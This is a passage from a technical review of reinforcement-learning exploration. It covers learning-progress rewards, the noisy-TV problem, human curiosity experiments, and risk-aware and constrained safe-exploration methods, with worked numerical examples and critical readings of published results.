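The scale of the bonus matters over several steps, even without an external reward, because the agent adds up bonuses along each route. Suppose one route has a single transition with a disagreement variance of 10, and another has two transitions with a variance of 4 each. An agent that sums variances prefers the first route (10 to 8). An agent that sums standard deviations prefers the second (4 to about 3.2), although both agents rank the individual transitions in the same order.

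## Rewarding improvement in prediction

Instead of estimating how uncertain an agent is, a designer can reward it for learning progress, the improvement in its predictions over time. As before, suppose a model's average squared error is e² + ρ², where ρ is the standard deviation of the noise. If training reduces the model's own error from e₁ to e₂, the average progress is

(e₁² + ρ²) − (e₂² + ρ²) = e₁² − e₂².

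The noise cancels when the reward is the drop in squared error. In the earlier example, the model's prediction for a new corridor is off by 1, and the noisy TV has ρ = 10. If training halves the error in the corridor, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, so the agent gets a reward of 0.75. The TV's average squared error is about 100 both before and after training, so the agent gets no reward on average for watching it, and this requires no estimate of how noisy the TV is.

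### Early versions

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, Schmidhuber's earlier reward, because prediction error attracts the agent to noise. The system has a world model that predicts the next observation and a second network that predicts the size of the world model's error. The agent's reward is the drop in this predicted error after each round of training.

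If the second network is a simple table, its estimate c moves a fraction β of the way towards each new error q. The reward is then

c − [ c + β(q − c) ] = β(c − q),

or β times the expected error minus the actual error. For noise the model already understands, c is the average of q, so the reward averages zero. Schmidhuber tested the system in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. Its error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

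*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) applied the idea to optimistic agents by replacing visit counts with measured accuracy and progress, and proved that one of its two agents converges. In a replication with the same title, Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) could reproduce the experiments only in part because the original protocol left out some details. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, 2020) treats novelty bonuses such as visit counts as indirect estimates of future progress. These estimates are poor for a noisy TV, where a rarely seen image doesn't mean there is anything to learn.

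A simpler version of the reward compares the model's error on one outcome before and after training on that same outcome. This brings the noise back. Suppose the model predicts m, observes y and moves its prediction a fraction α of the way towards y. Its error on y falls from |y − m| to (1 − α)|y − m|, so the measured progress is

α |y − m|,

which is just the prediction error multiplied by a constant. An agent with this reward would watch the TV. To measure real progress, the agent has to test the model on outcomes it has not yet trained on.

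### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues do this in Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The method works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, and the dynamics model predicts the result. The agent records ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error over all pixels.
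2. It stores the transition in a large buffer, and the error ε in a short queue together with the observation and action.
3. It receives the reward r = g − ε, where g is the error model's prediction for that observation and action.
4. Every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the buffer and the error model trains on the queue. The errors in the queue come from before this update, so g describes the previous version of the dynamics model.

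The intrinsic reward is zero until the queue is full. After that, the agent multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds it to any external reward. Apart from the logarithm, r has the same form as Schmidhuber's reward with a table.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. Halving the mean squared error earns ln 2, or 0.69, however small the error already is. If an update removes the model's whole error e, and the observation has enough pixels for the mean squared error to stay close to its average, the reward is about

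ln( 1 + e²/ρ² ).

This reward has the same form as the information measure in IDS. With e = 1, the reward is 0.69 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.01 if it is 100, so the same improvement earns a smaller reward on a noisier transition. As in IDS, improvements too small to matter can still earn a large reward where there is almost no noise.

### What the theory proves

Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, which suggests that more information always earns more. Their theorem is weaker. It concerns an agent with beliefs p(θ) about which model θ is right before it sees a dataset. The theoretical reward is

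R = average of ln MSE(θ) over p(θ) − ln MSE(θ*),

where MSE(θ) is the mean squared error of model θ on the data and θ* is the model that fits best. They prove that R is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c, and that under certain conditions R is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This does not determine how R ranks two datasets that both provide some information.

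R can rank datasets in the wrong order. Suppose c is 1 and the agent considers three models equally likely. The first dataset is about 8,100 times less probable under one model than under the other two. The second is about 55 times less probable under two of the models than under the third. The second dataset provides more information, 0.92 nats compared with 0.41, because it leaves little doubt about which model is right. But R is higher for the first, at 3.0 compared with 2.7.

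The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, so it does not cover a noisy TV in an otherwise predictable room. R averages over all the models the agent considers possible, whereas LPM averages the past errors of a single network. The theorem therefore does not show that LPM's actual reward measures information gain.

A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. It states that if the average in R is replaced with the error of one randomly chosen model, the reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information. This can happen only if the chosen model fits the data better than θ*, but Hou and colleagues say that θ* fits best in practice. There is still a reason to average, because the reward would be zero if the randomly chosen model were θ* itself.

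### How LPM performed

The handwritten-digit test described earlier, in which LPM's rewards faded sooner than those of an aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), also included Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (EDT). EDT rewards observations that are far from those already seen in the same episode, and it never stopped preferring the random digits.

Hou and colleagues then used a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states and no external reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, choosing to stand still replaced the next observation with a random photograph. Over ten runs, LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, EDT visited the most with 1,276, but LPM was close behind at about 1,269, a figure inferred from its reported average across all three versions.

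Across the three versions, LPM visited an average of 95 more states than the next best method, or 7.6 percent more. However, LPM visited about 165 more states with the noisy wall than without it. There is no obvious reason why noise should help, so chance differences between runs may be about as large as LPM's lead.

A version of Mountain Car tests continuous actions. The researchers added a control that, when positive, freezes the car and returns random numbers in place of its position and speed. The table shows the percentage of the state space each method visited, averaged over five seeds. EME rewards transitions between states that are far apart by a learned measure of distance.

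| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| ICM | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it ranked only fifth of seven without noise. Its 6-point lead over the ensemble under noise is also uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that lead is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. The evidence that LPM resists noise better than ICM or EME is much stronger.

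The number of values in an observation may help explain the wide spread of LPM's results. In an image of 160 by 120 random colour pixels, the mean squared error is taken over 57,600 values and varies by less than 1 percent from one image to the next. This makes screens of random pixels an easy test for LPM, which can readily detect that its error has stopped falling. When an observation contains only a few random numbers, a single error can be much larger or smaller than average by chance, and the reward fluctuates accordingly.

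On Atari, the agents also received the game's own reward. Hou and colleagues used Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, each with and without idle actions that displayed random photographs. LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. The noise lowered its score by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored highest in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with it. The game's reward gives every agent some reason to stop idling, so these results isolate the effect of the intrinsic rewards less well than the maze results do.

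LPM also began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 40 to 50 million for RND. That test had no added noise, but it shows that rewarding progress can also work when external rewards are very rare. In Lava Crossing, a small grid world where a wrong step is fatal, LPM did no better than ICM, but both did much better than the other methods.

### Rewarding the progress still to come

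LPM looks back at how much the model has improved. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead estimate how much it can still improve. They start from the total fall in error, over all past transitions, that each update of the model causes. When the agent adds up these totals over the whole of training without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel. A transition visited at time t then contributes

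error at time t − error at the end of training.

The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the model's error just after each update, and the agent's reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. If the estimate were exact, the agent would receive a reward for any learnable transition, even one it had not yet made progress on.

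In practice, the critic can mistake slow learning for noise, as an AMA can. Suppose the model's error on a predictable transition is 5 and each update reduces it by only 0.05. A critic that closely fit its current training data would estimate a final error of about 4.95, even though the true final error is zero, and the agent would receive almost no reward. The method therefore works best if the model learns quickly or the critic generalizes from similar states.

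Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Each cell in the left half had its own fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random picture on every visit. A model had to predict the picture from the cell's position. The agents started in the random half and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable left half, where a model that has learned nothing useful scores about 7, and the share of the last 5,000 steps each agent spent there. All figures are averages over five seeds.

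| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, given the pictures | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Progress on the same outcome | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, table as critic | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, network as critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
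| True noise level subtracted | 1.74 | 95.3% |

RND stayed on the noisy side when given the pictures, but spread its visits more evenly when given only the position. Neither version measures whether a cell is learnable.

The fourth row shows the simpler version of learning progress, which measures improvement on the outcome the model has just trained on. This version did much better than prediction error, so the earlier calculation, which assumes that every update moves the prediction by a fixed fraction, does not fully describe this network. It still did worse than a random walk. Bhaskara and Wang call this version Schmidhuber's, but it lacks the second network he used to predict errors, so the result doesn't show how his original system would have performed.

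The reasons the other agents succeeded or failed are less clear. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result of visit counts to time wasted in the random half, but that agent spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random walk did and still ended with more than twice the random walk's error. The agent with a table as its critic spent about as little time in the learnable half as the same-outcome agent but had a much lower error. The order of visits may matter, because the model trains only on the latest cell and could overwrite what it has learned about others.

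The noise in the random half is also unusually easy to subtract. The best forecast for each pixel is one half, which is off by one half whether the pixel turns out black or white. A trained model therefore makes the same total error, about 7.07, on every random picture, and the critic came within 5 percent of this value after 400 steps. Noise whose size varied from visit to visit would be harder to subtract. The random walk also had an advantage because the learnable half was next to the start and there were no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang deliberately left out ensembles, which need several models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a critic works better than ensemble disagreement.

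### Slow, noisy and false progress

Noise cancels out of the average progress, but an agent has to estimate progress from a limited number of outcomes. If it compares the average squared error of 100 outcomes with that of the next 100, the difference for the noisy TV is typically about 20 in either direction. The corridor's reward can never exceed 1, so an agent that picks the highest recent estimate will often pick the TV. Reducing the TV's typical difference to 1 would take about 40,000 outcomes on each side of the comparison. Logarithms reduce this problem because they measure relative changes, but they don't remove it.

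Comparing errors over a longer period measures progress more accurately, but the reward responds more slowly to changes. If the agent compares its current error with one from long ago, it keeps receiving a reward after the learning has stopped. With a short period, the agent may mistake difficult material for noise, because it may practise for a long time before its predictions improve, and until then its measured progress is zero in both cases. Schmidhuber wanted his agent to learn easy things before hard ones, but an agent that drops everything without quick results may never learn the hard ones.

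An agent rewarded for improving its predictions can keep earning reward by forgetting and relearning the same thing. If the squared error in one room falls from 4 to 1 during each visit and rises back to 4 while the agent trains elsewhere, the agent earns 3 on every visit, even though it knows no more than it did a cycle earlier. Returning may be worthwhile if the agent needs to remember the room, but another visit will not fix the forgetting, which is caused by how the network learns.

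An agent rewarded for progress can also avoid a task it needs to relearn, because when the task changes, errors rise and progress becomes negative. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend rewarding the size of the change in error, whether it rises or falls. They note that people also explore more after a sudden change. In one experiment they cite, the share of exploratory responses rose from 5 percent to 40 percent within three or four trials and then fell back.

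With absolute values, however, chance fluctuations no longer cancel. If the TV's measured progress varies around zero with a standard deviation of 20, its average absolute value is about 16, far more than the reward available in the corridor. Schmidhuber's 1991 paper avoids this problem with a network that learns the average change that training makes to the model's prediction. The reward is the absolute value of that average. Noise pushes the prediction up as often as down, so its effects cancel before the agent takes the absolute value. For a model that moves a fraction α towards each outcome, the reward is α times the size of the model's error, excluding the noise. The network still needs many noisy outcomes to estimate the average change accurately.

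### Learnable but useless

Even an exact measure of progress doesn't show whether something is worth learning, and neither does information gain. If the TV showed a fixed set of a million pictures in a fixed order, the agent could make real progress for a very long time by memorising them. The pictures in the learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid are similar, since their only purpose is to be predicted.

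Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi object to the claim that learning progress does not indicate how useful an activity is for an agent's goals. They point to agents that use progress to choose between goals of increasing difficulty, and so gradually learn to achieve them. But they accept that such agents track how often they succeed at each goal because falling prediction error is the wrong measure for this purpose. This makes progress relevant to the goals the agent already has, though a designer or a separate rule must still supply goals worth pursuing.

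Some researchers ask language models to supply them, on the theory that these models have learned what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a potion-brewing game where players chose which recipes to work on. People gradually explored and learned a variety of recipes, while most of the models either kept repeating one they had solved or performed poorly. The recipes were fixed and the feedback was never random, so the experiment does not test how language models respond to noise. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents do not choose actions by the expected improvement in their predictions, but it reports no experiments.

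### Do people follow learning progress?

Hou and colleagues took their inspiration from an experiment with 382 people in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). Participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, participants made 250 guesses about families of their choice.

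Ten and colleagues tried to predict these choices from each person's recent success rate and recent progress, measured as the change in that rate. A model with both measures fitted best for more than 70 percent of participants. However, the weight on progress was small on average and varied widely between people. The progress measure is also noisy. It compares the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses, and with seven or eight guesses in each part, chance alone makes the success rate for the random family appear to change by about 26 percentage points.

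Ten and colleagues told about half of the participants to prepare for a test on all four families. These participants spent 37 percent of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23 percent for those who were free to do as they liked. Among people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought out families with a low success rate. The progress group also spent less time on the random family. Ten and colleagues identified these groups from their choices, so the comparison doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

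*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, found that people stayed longer with noisy but learnable sequences when they were making more progress. Novelty also influenced which sequence they chose next. *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024) found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds who played a similar game.

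An experiment closer to the noisy TV produced a different result. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 57 people to search a network of 61 images for goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the images formed a region without rewards, where most actions led to another image at random. Participants had to reach a goal five times, and in practice each could find only one of the three.

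Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for a better one, and they did not explore the random region any less as the rounds went on. Some participants who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring that region, although they had nothing to gain. Poor memory does not seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the whole path to the goal.

A model in which agents seek rarely seen images predicted the participants' choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues count measures of learning progress as a kind of information gain, so the result is indirect evidence against progress as the main motive in this task. They caution that their model has about 30 parameters and may summarise the behaviour without describing how people think. The random region also kept showing new images and,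 as far as the participants knew, might have led to a better goal, whereas guessing about the random monsters could not lead to anything new.

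## Risky regions and unrewarding regions

In the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, people kept exploring a region that was random and contained no rewards. A region can have either property without the other, and neither makes it dangerous or useless to learn about. Exploration rules respond differently to randomness, lack of reward, danger, and lack of anything useful to learn, so a remedy for one may not address another.

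### Four separate properties

A region is noisy if its outcomes stay unpredictable no matter how much data the agent has. It is low in average reward if the agent would earn more elsewhere. It is dangerous if a visit can cause lasting harm, and useless to learn about if nothing the agent could learn there would improve a later decision.

Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward the faster it delivers. Each of these examples has only one of the four properties:

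- Noisy: a lift with random waiting times that is still the fastest way up on average.
- Dangerous: a shortcut that always saves ten seconds and always damages a painting, which the reward does not count.
- Low in reward: a stop to read a floor plan, which takes five seconds and shows the fastest route.
- Useless to learn about: a long pattern of coloured tiles on the wall of the fastest route.

The table shows how three kinds of agent would behave.

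| Example | Optimism about average reward | Information gain as the only reward | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Tries it until the average is clear, then keeps using it | Stops once it knows the distribution of waiting times | Uses it, but prefers a less noisy source of the same information |
| Shortcut | Takes it every time | Takes it until it knows the result | Takes it every time |
| Floor plan | Skips it once it knows that stopping costs time | Reads it once | Reads it if the information is worth five seconds |
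| Tiles | Ignores the pattern | Studies the pattern until it knows it | Ignores the pattern if it counts only information about the best action |

None of these rules contains a term for harm, so none of them prevents the agent from taking the shortcut. If the designer subtracted 1,000 from the reward whenever the agent damaged the painting, the shortcut would also have a low average reward, and an optimistic agent would stop using it after one try. Estimating noise would not help with the shortcut or the tiles, because neither is noisy.

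### Time lost and task failure

An agent can spend much of its time in a useless place and still complete its task. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, tested this in a four-room maze with the start in the top left and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom-left room, one number in the agent's observation took a new random value on every step.

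The experiment compared two agents. One combined proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, with RND's novelty bonus and a reward for reaching the goal. The other used Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL), which uses neither a reward nor a bonus. An SGCRL agent learns a representation of each state and heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. If it visits a state without reaching the goal, training makes that state's representation less like the goal's, so the agent moves on to other states.

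| Measure | PPO with RND | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success with noise | about 11% | about 8% |
| Maze cells visited without noise | 82% | 90% |
| Maze cells visited with noise | 91% | 36% |

PPO with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as SGCRL, even after it had found the goal. Its success rate fell only slightly more than SGCRL's because an episode counted as a success if the agent reached the goal at any point. An agent could therefore spend most of an episode in the noisy room and still succeed.

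The cell counts also mostly reflect time spent in the noisy room. Noise raises the number of cells from 121 to 371, because each position in that room counts as a different cell for each range of the random number. If there are eleven ranges, an agent that stood still there for 25 steps would visit about ten cells on average.

The results do not show how much of the extra time the novelty bonus caused, since the two agents differ in almost every respect. In the classic four-room layout, the noisy room is also on one of the two routes to the goal, so some of the time spent there was useful. Running PPO with and without RND, in the same maze with and without noise, would isolate the bonus's effect.

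In another version of the maze, the agent could move freely along a third dimension irrelevant to reaching the goal. PPO with RND visited 65 percent of the 1,331 cells, and SGCRL visited 40 percent. This maze had no added noise, so a noise estimate would not have prevented the wasted effort. SGCRL wasted less effort because it looks for a particular goal. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a simplified version of SGCRL a goal that did not exist, it covered the whole maze and then wandered at random.

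In longer tasks, an agent that loses time can fail. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. The Atari games in these tests sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moved back and forth between two rooms. The agent's mean score with this bonus was 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 8,152 for RND.

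### Why an optimistic agent tries harmful actions

If payoffs lie between −1,000 and 10, an optimistic agent gives an untried action an upper bound of 10, which no other action's bound can exceed. The agent will therefore try it, even if the true payoff is −1,000. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes this criticism of the R-max algorithm, which treats unexplored actions optimistically and so makes no attempt to avoid danger. An optimistic agent can leave an action untried only if prior knowledge, or experience with similar actions, already puts that action's upper bound below that of a better one.

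One try is usually enough to learn to avoid an action if its harm is certain and the reward reflects that harm. Rare harm can take many more tries to detect. For example, if an action gives a reward of 5 on 99 percent of tries and −95 on the rest, its average is 4 and its standard deviation is about 10, as with the noisy option in an earlier example. An agent using the UCB rule from that example would try the action about 1,840 times, and receive the −95 reward about 18 times, before settling on the quiet option, which averages 5.

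There is an 82 percent chance that the first 20 tries all pay 5. If they do, a noise-aware agent that estimates noise only from those payoffs would treat the action as an unusually reliable source of information.

A single loss of 1,000 adds a fixed amount to regret, which becomes negligible over a long enough run. This reasoning fails if the harm is permanent. Many guarantees for decision processes assume that the agent can always return to where it was, or that each episode starts afresh.

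Games satisfy this assumption, so they are a poor test of dangerous exploration. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* argues that a curious player who loses a game loses only the time needed to play through it again. Its agents therefore count the novelty they expect to find after a game over as well as before it. Agents trained only on the novelty bonus found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge this way, and one run found 21. The same choice would be dangerous for a machine that can break, because it removes most of the penalty for ending an episode.

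### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotic optimality, a very general learning guarantee, conflicts with safety. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. In the strong version this happens with probability 1, and in the weak version it holds on average over time. BayesExp, the agent described earlier that limits its curiosity, satisfies the weak version.

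The phrase "from its current position" means that an agent can fall into a trap without violating the guarantee, because once no action can improve its situation, every action is optimal.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns close to the maximum reward forever. Suppose an agent with the strong guarantee has many opportunities to carry out some plan but does so only ten times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the eleventh attempt, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent never makes that attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment it would keep passing up the maximum reward, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.

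Some of those plans may destroy it. If each attempt at a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ,

which approaches zero. With ε = 0.01, this is below 1 percent after 500 attempts. The agent can escape only if the opportunity to destroy itself eventually disappears, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a similar result for the weak guarantee.

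An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected discount-weighted average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action. An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs will then stop trying the second action, even though this may be a mistake.

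The theorem depends on requiring an agent to do well in every computable environment, including contrived ones where the eleventh attempt brings endless reward. It also describes the limit of an infinite run and does not estimate how soon disaster would come. UCB and similar algorithms have guarantees for much narrower classes of problems, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But Cohen and colleagues add that agents designed for low regret in environments without traps are already known to fall into traps in environments that have them.

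As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain by watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, some cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge, so the test shows the value of that knowledge more than the merits of a particular exploration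 rule. Mentee can still enter a trap by mistake when it chooses its own actions.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A designer can make an agent more cautious by changing how it values uncertain returns. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α,

where q(u) is the return that the agent falls short of with probability u. For a critic that represents the return distribution by 20 equally weighted quantiles, the 10 percent CVaR is the average of the two lowest.

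Unlike variance, CVaR can distinguish danger from harmless variation. Suppose one option usually gives a reward of 5 but gives 105 on 1 percent of tries, and another usually gives 7 but gives −93 on 1 percent of tries. Both have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 9.95, so an agent that penalised variance would treat them as equal. The 10 percent CVaR, however, is 5 for the option with the rare gain and −3 for the one with the rare loss.

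Both measures can make an agent reject the best policy. For normally distributed payoffs, the 10 percent CVaR is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. In the original example, this gives −11.5 for the noisy option (mean 6, standard deviation 10) and 3.2 for the quiet one (mean 5, standard deviation 1). An agent that ranks single payoffs by CVaR will always pick the quiet option and earn 1 less per round on average, even once it knows both distributions exactly. An agent strongly averse to noise could likewise miss a goal in a noisy area, as in the GridChaos settings with more noise around the goal.

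The ranking can change if the agent applies CVaR to its total reward. Over 1,000 rounds, the noisy option's total has a mean of 6,000 and a standard deviation of 316, so its CVaR is about 5,445. The quiet option's is about 4,944. Beyond about 250 rounds, the noisy option has the higher CVaR because gains and losses largely average out. If a single loss could end the run, later gains could not offset it, and caution about each payoff would make more sense.

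CVaR also can't protect an agent from a danger missing from its data. If the agent tried the action with the rare loss of 95 20 times without seeing that loss, its estimated CVaR would be 5. To account for what it hasn't seen, the agent must be pessimistic about its own estimates, for example by ranking actions by the lower end of a confidence interval. This lowers the scores of rarely tried actions, but an agent that always ranks actions this way may never collect the data that would raise those scores.

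### Switching between optimism and pessimism

Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose between optimism and pessimism as it learns. Their method, TOP, trains two critics that estimate return distributions. As in OAC, it values actions at m + βσ, where m is the critics' average and σ is their disagreement. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm sets β to −1, which is pessimistic, or to 0, which Moskovitz and colleagues count as optimistic because learned value estimates tend to be too high. The bandit's feedback is the change in total reward from the previous episode to this one.

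In simulated robot tasks, a fixed optimistic setting did better on HalfCheetah and a fixed pessimistic one did better on Hopper. TOP matched the better setting in both. On Ant, it became more pessimistic during the first half of training and more optimistic afterwards. TOP's mean scores over ten runs were 13,144 on HalfCheetah and 3,688 on Hopper, compared with 11,170 and 3,392 for learning return distributions without switching. Switching therefore seems to have improved performance beyond the effect of learning the distributions.

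TOP uses pessimism to correct inflated value estimates, not to prevent accidents. Its bandit learns that optimism was harmful only from episodes in which optimism lowered the reward.

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, present ADEU, a framework that draws each action from a distribution centred on the agent's current policy. The distribution is wider when the agent is more uncertain about the state, so the agent experiments more in unfamiliar states. Unlike methods that use an exploration bonus, ADEU doesn't reward the agent for going to uncertain states.

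How an agent uses a novelty measure makes a large difference in tasks where the episode ends if the robot gets into an unsafe position. On Ant, an agent that received RND's novelty measure as a bonus had a mean reward of −2,658 over 15 runs. An ADEU agent that used the same measure to set the spread of its actions had a mean reward of 1,072. ADEU accepts any measure of uncertainty, so a measure that doesn't separate noise from the agent's lack of knowledge would still make it experiment too much in noisy states.

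### Do agents keep testing what harms them?

Few experiments measure how often an optimistic or curious agent returns to something harmful, and even fewer separate the effect of the exploration bonus from that of other causes.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that once its agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving in between laser gates. This is possibly because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so their novelty fades slowly. The agent may also have been seeking the skill of surviving near danger, since a successful jump over the skull does no harm. The paper doesn't count these episodes or report how often they ended in death.

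Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis count violations in a large grid where the agent should avoid certain cells. Entering one of these cells gives a reward of zero but does not end the episode. Their figures are averages over five runs.

| Exploration method | Mean reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 267 | 0.55 |
| Occasional random actions | 210 | 0.34 |
| UCB | 12,605 | 0.10 |
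| ADEU, based on visit counts | 59,865 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, based on learned costs | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, based on both | 19,255 | 0.00 |

The novelty bonus led to more violations than random exploration, but UCB led to fewer, so the table does not show that optimism in general makes agents repeat harmful actions. The comparison with ADEU is also unfair, because all three ADEU agents began with a safe policy for the states next to unsafe cells. The ADEU agent that used only costs had no violations but earned almost no reward.

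Agents without an exploration bonus can break constraints repeatedly too. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) tested lowering an ordinary learning agent's reward near forbidden areas to keep it away from them. At every safety margin tested, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. Adding a safety layer, which corrects each action before the agent takes it, reduced violations to zero.

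The grid used to test Mentee cannot settle the question either, because an agent that enters a permanent trap cannot leave and repeat the mistake.

### Gathering information within constraints

Safe exploration methods usually measure harm separately from reward, as a cost, and set a limit on it. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget d. The damaged painting would count as a cost, however much time the shortcut saved.

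*ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) combines optimism about information with pessimism about cost. Its agent keeps a set of environment models that fit its data, and treats a policy as safe only if the policy's expected cost stays within the budget under all of them. Among the safe policies, it chooses the one expected to encounter the most epistemic uncertainty. After a number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

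Suppose the budget is 10 and a promising policy has an estimated cost of 6, give or take 5. Its worst-case cost is 11, so the agent is not allowed to use it. If trying similar, safe policies reduces the margin to 3, the worst case falls to 9 and the agent can use the policy. An agent that maximised only reward might never try those safe policies, because they may earn little reward.

Safe exploration can give an agent a good reason to sample noisy, unrewarding places. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) defines a state as safe if a measured quantity, such as the distance from a cliff edge, is above a threshold. The agent knows how fast this quantity can change with distance. Suppose the threshold is 0, the estimate at the agent's position is 4, and the quantity can fall by at most 2 per metre. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1,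 four measurements give a lower bound of 3 (two standard errors below the estimate), so everything within 1.5 metres is safe. With a standard deviation of 10, the agent would need 400 measurements to reach the same conclusion. The extra samples are useful if the only good route lies just beyond the area the agent already knows to be safe.

In tests with a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during learning. OPAX, which seeks information without a safety constraint, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism both incurred costs, but they reached higher final rewards than ActSafe. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data before safety counted. After that, it broke the constraints far less than earlier methods, but it still broke them sometimes. The proof of safety requires well-calibrated uncertainty,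 which a neural network may not provide.

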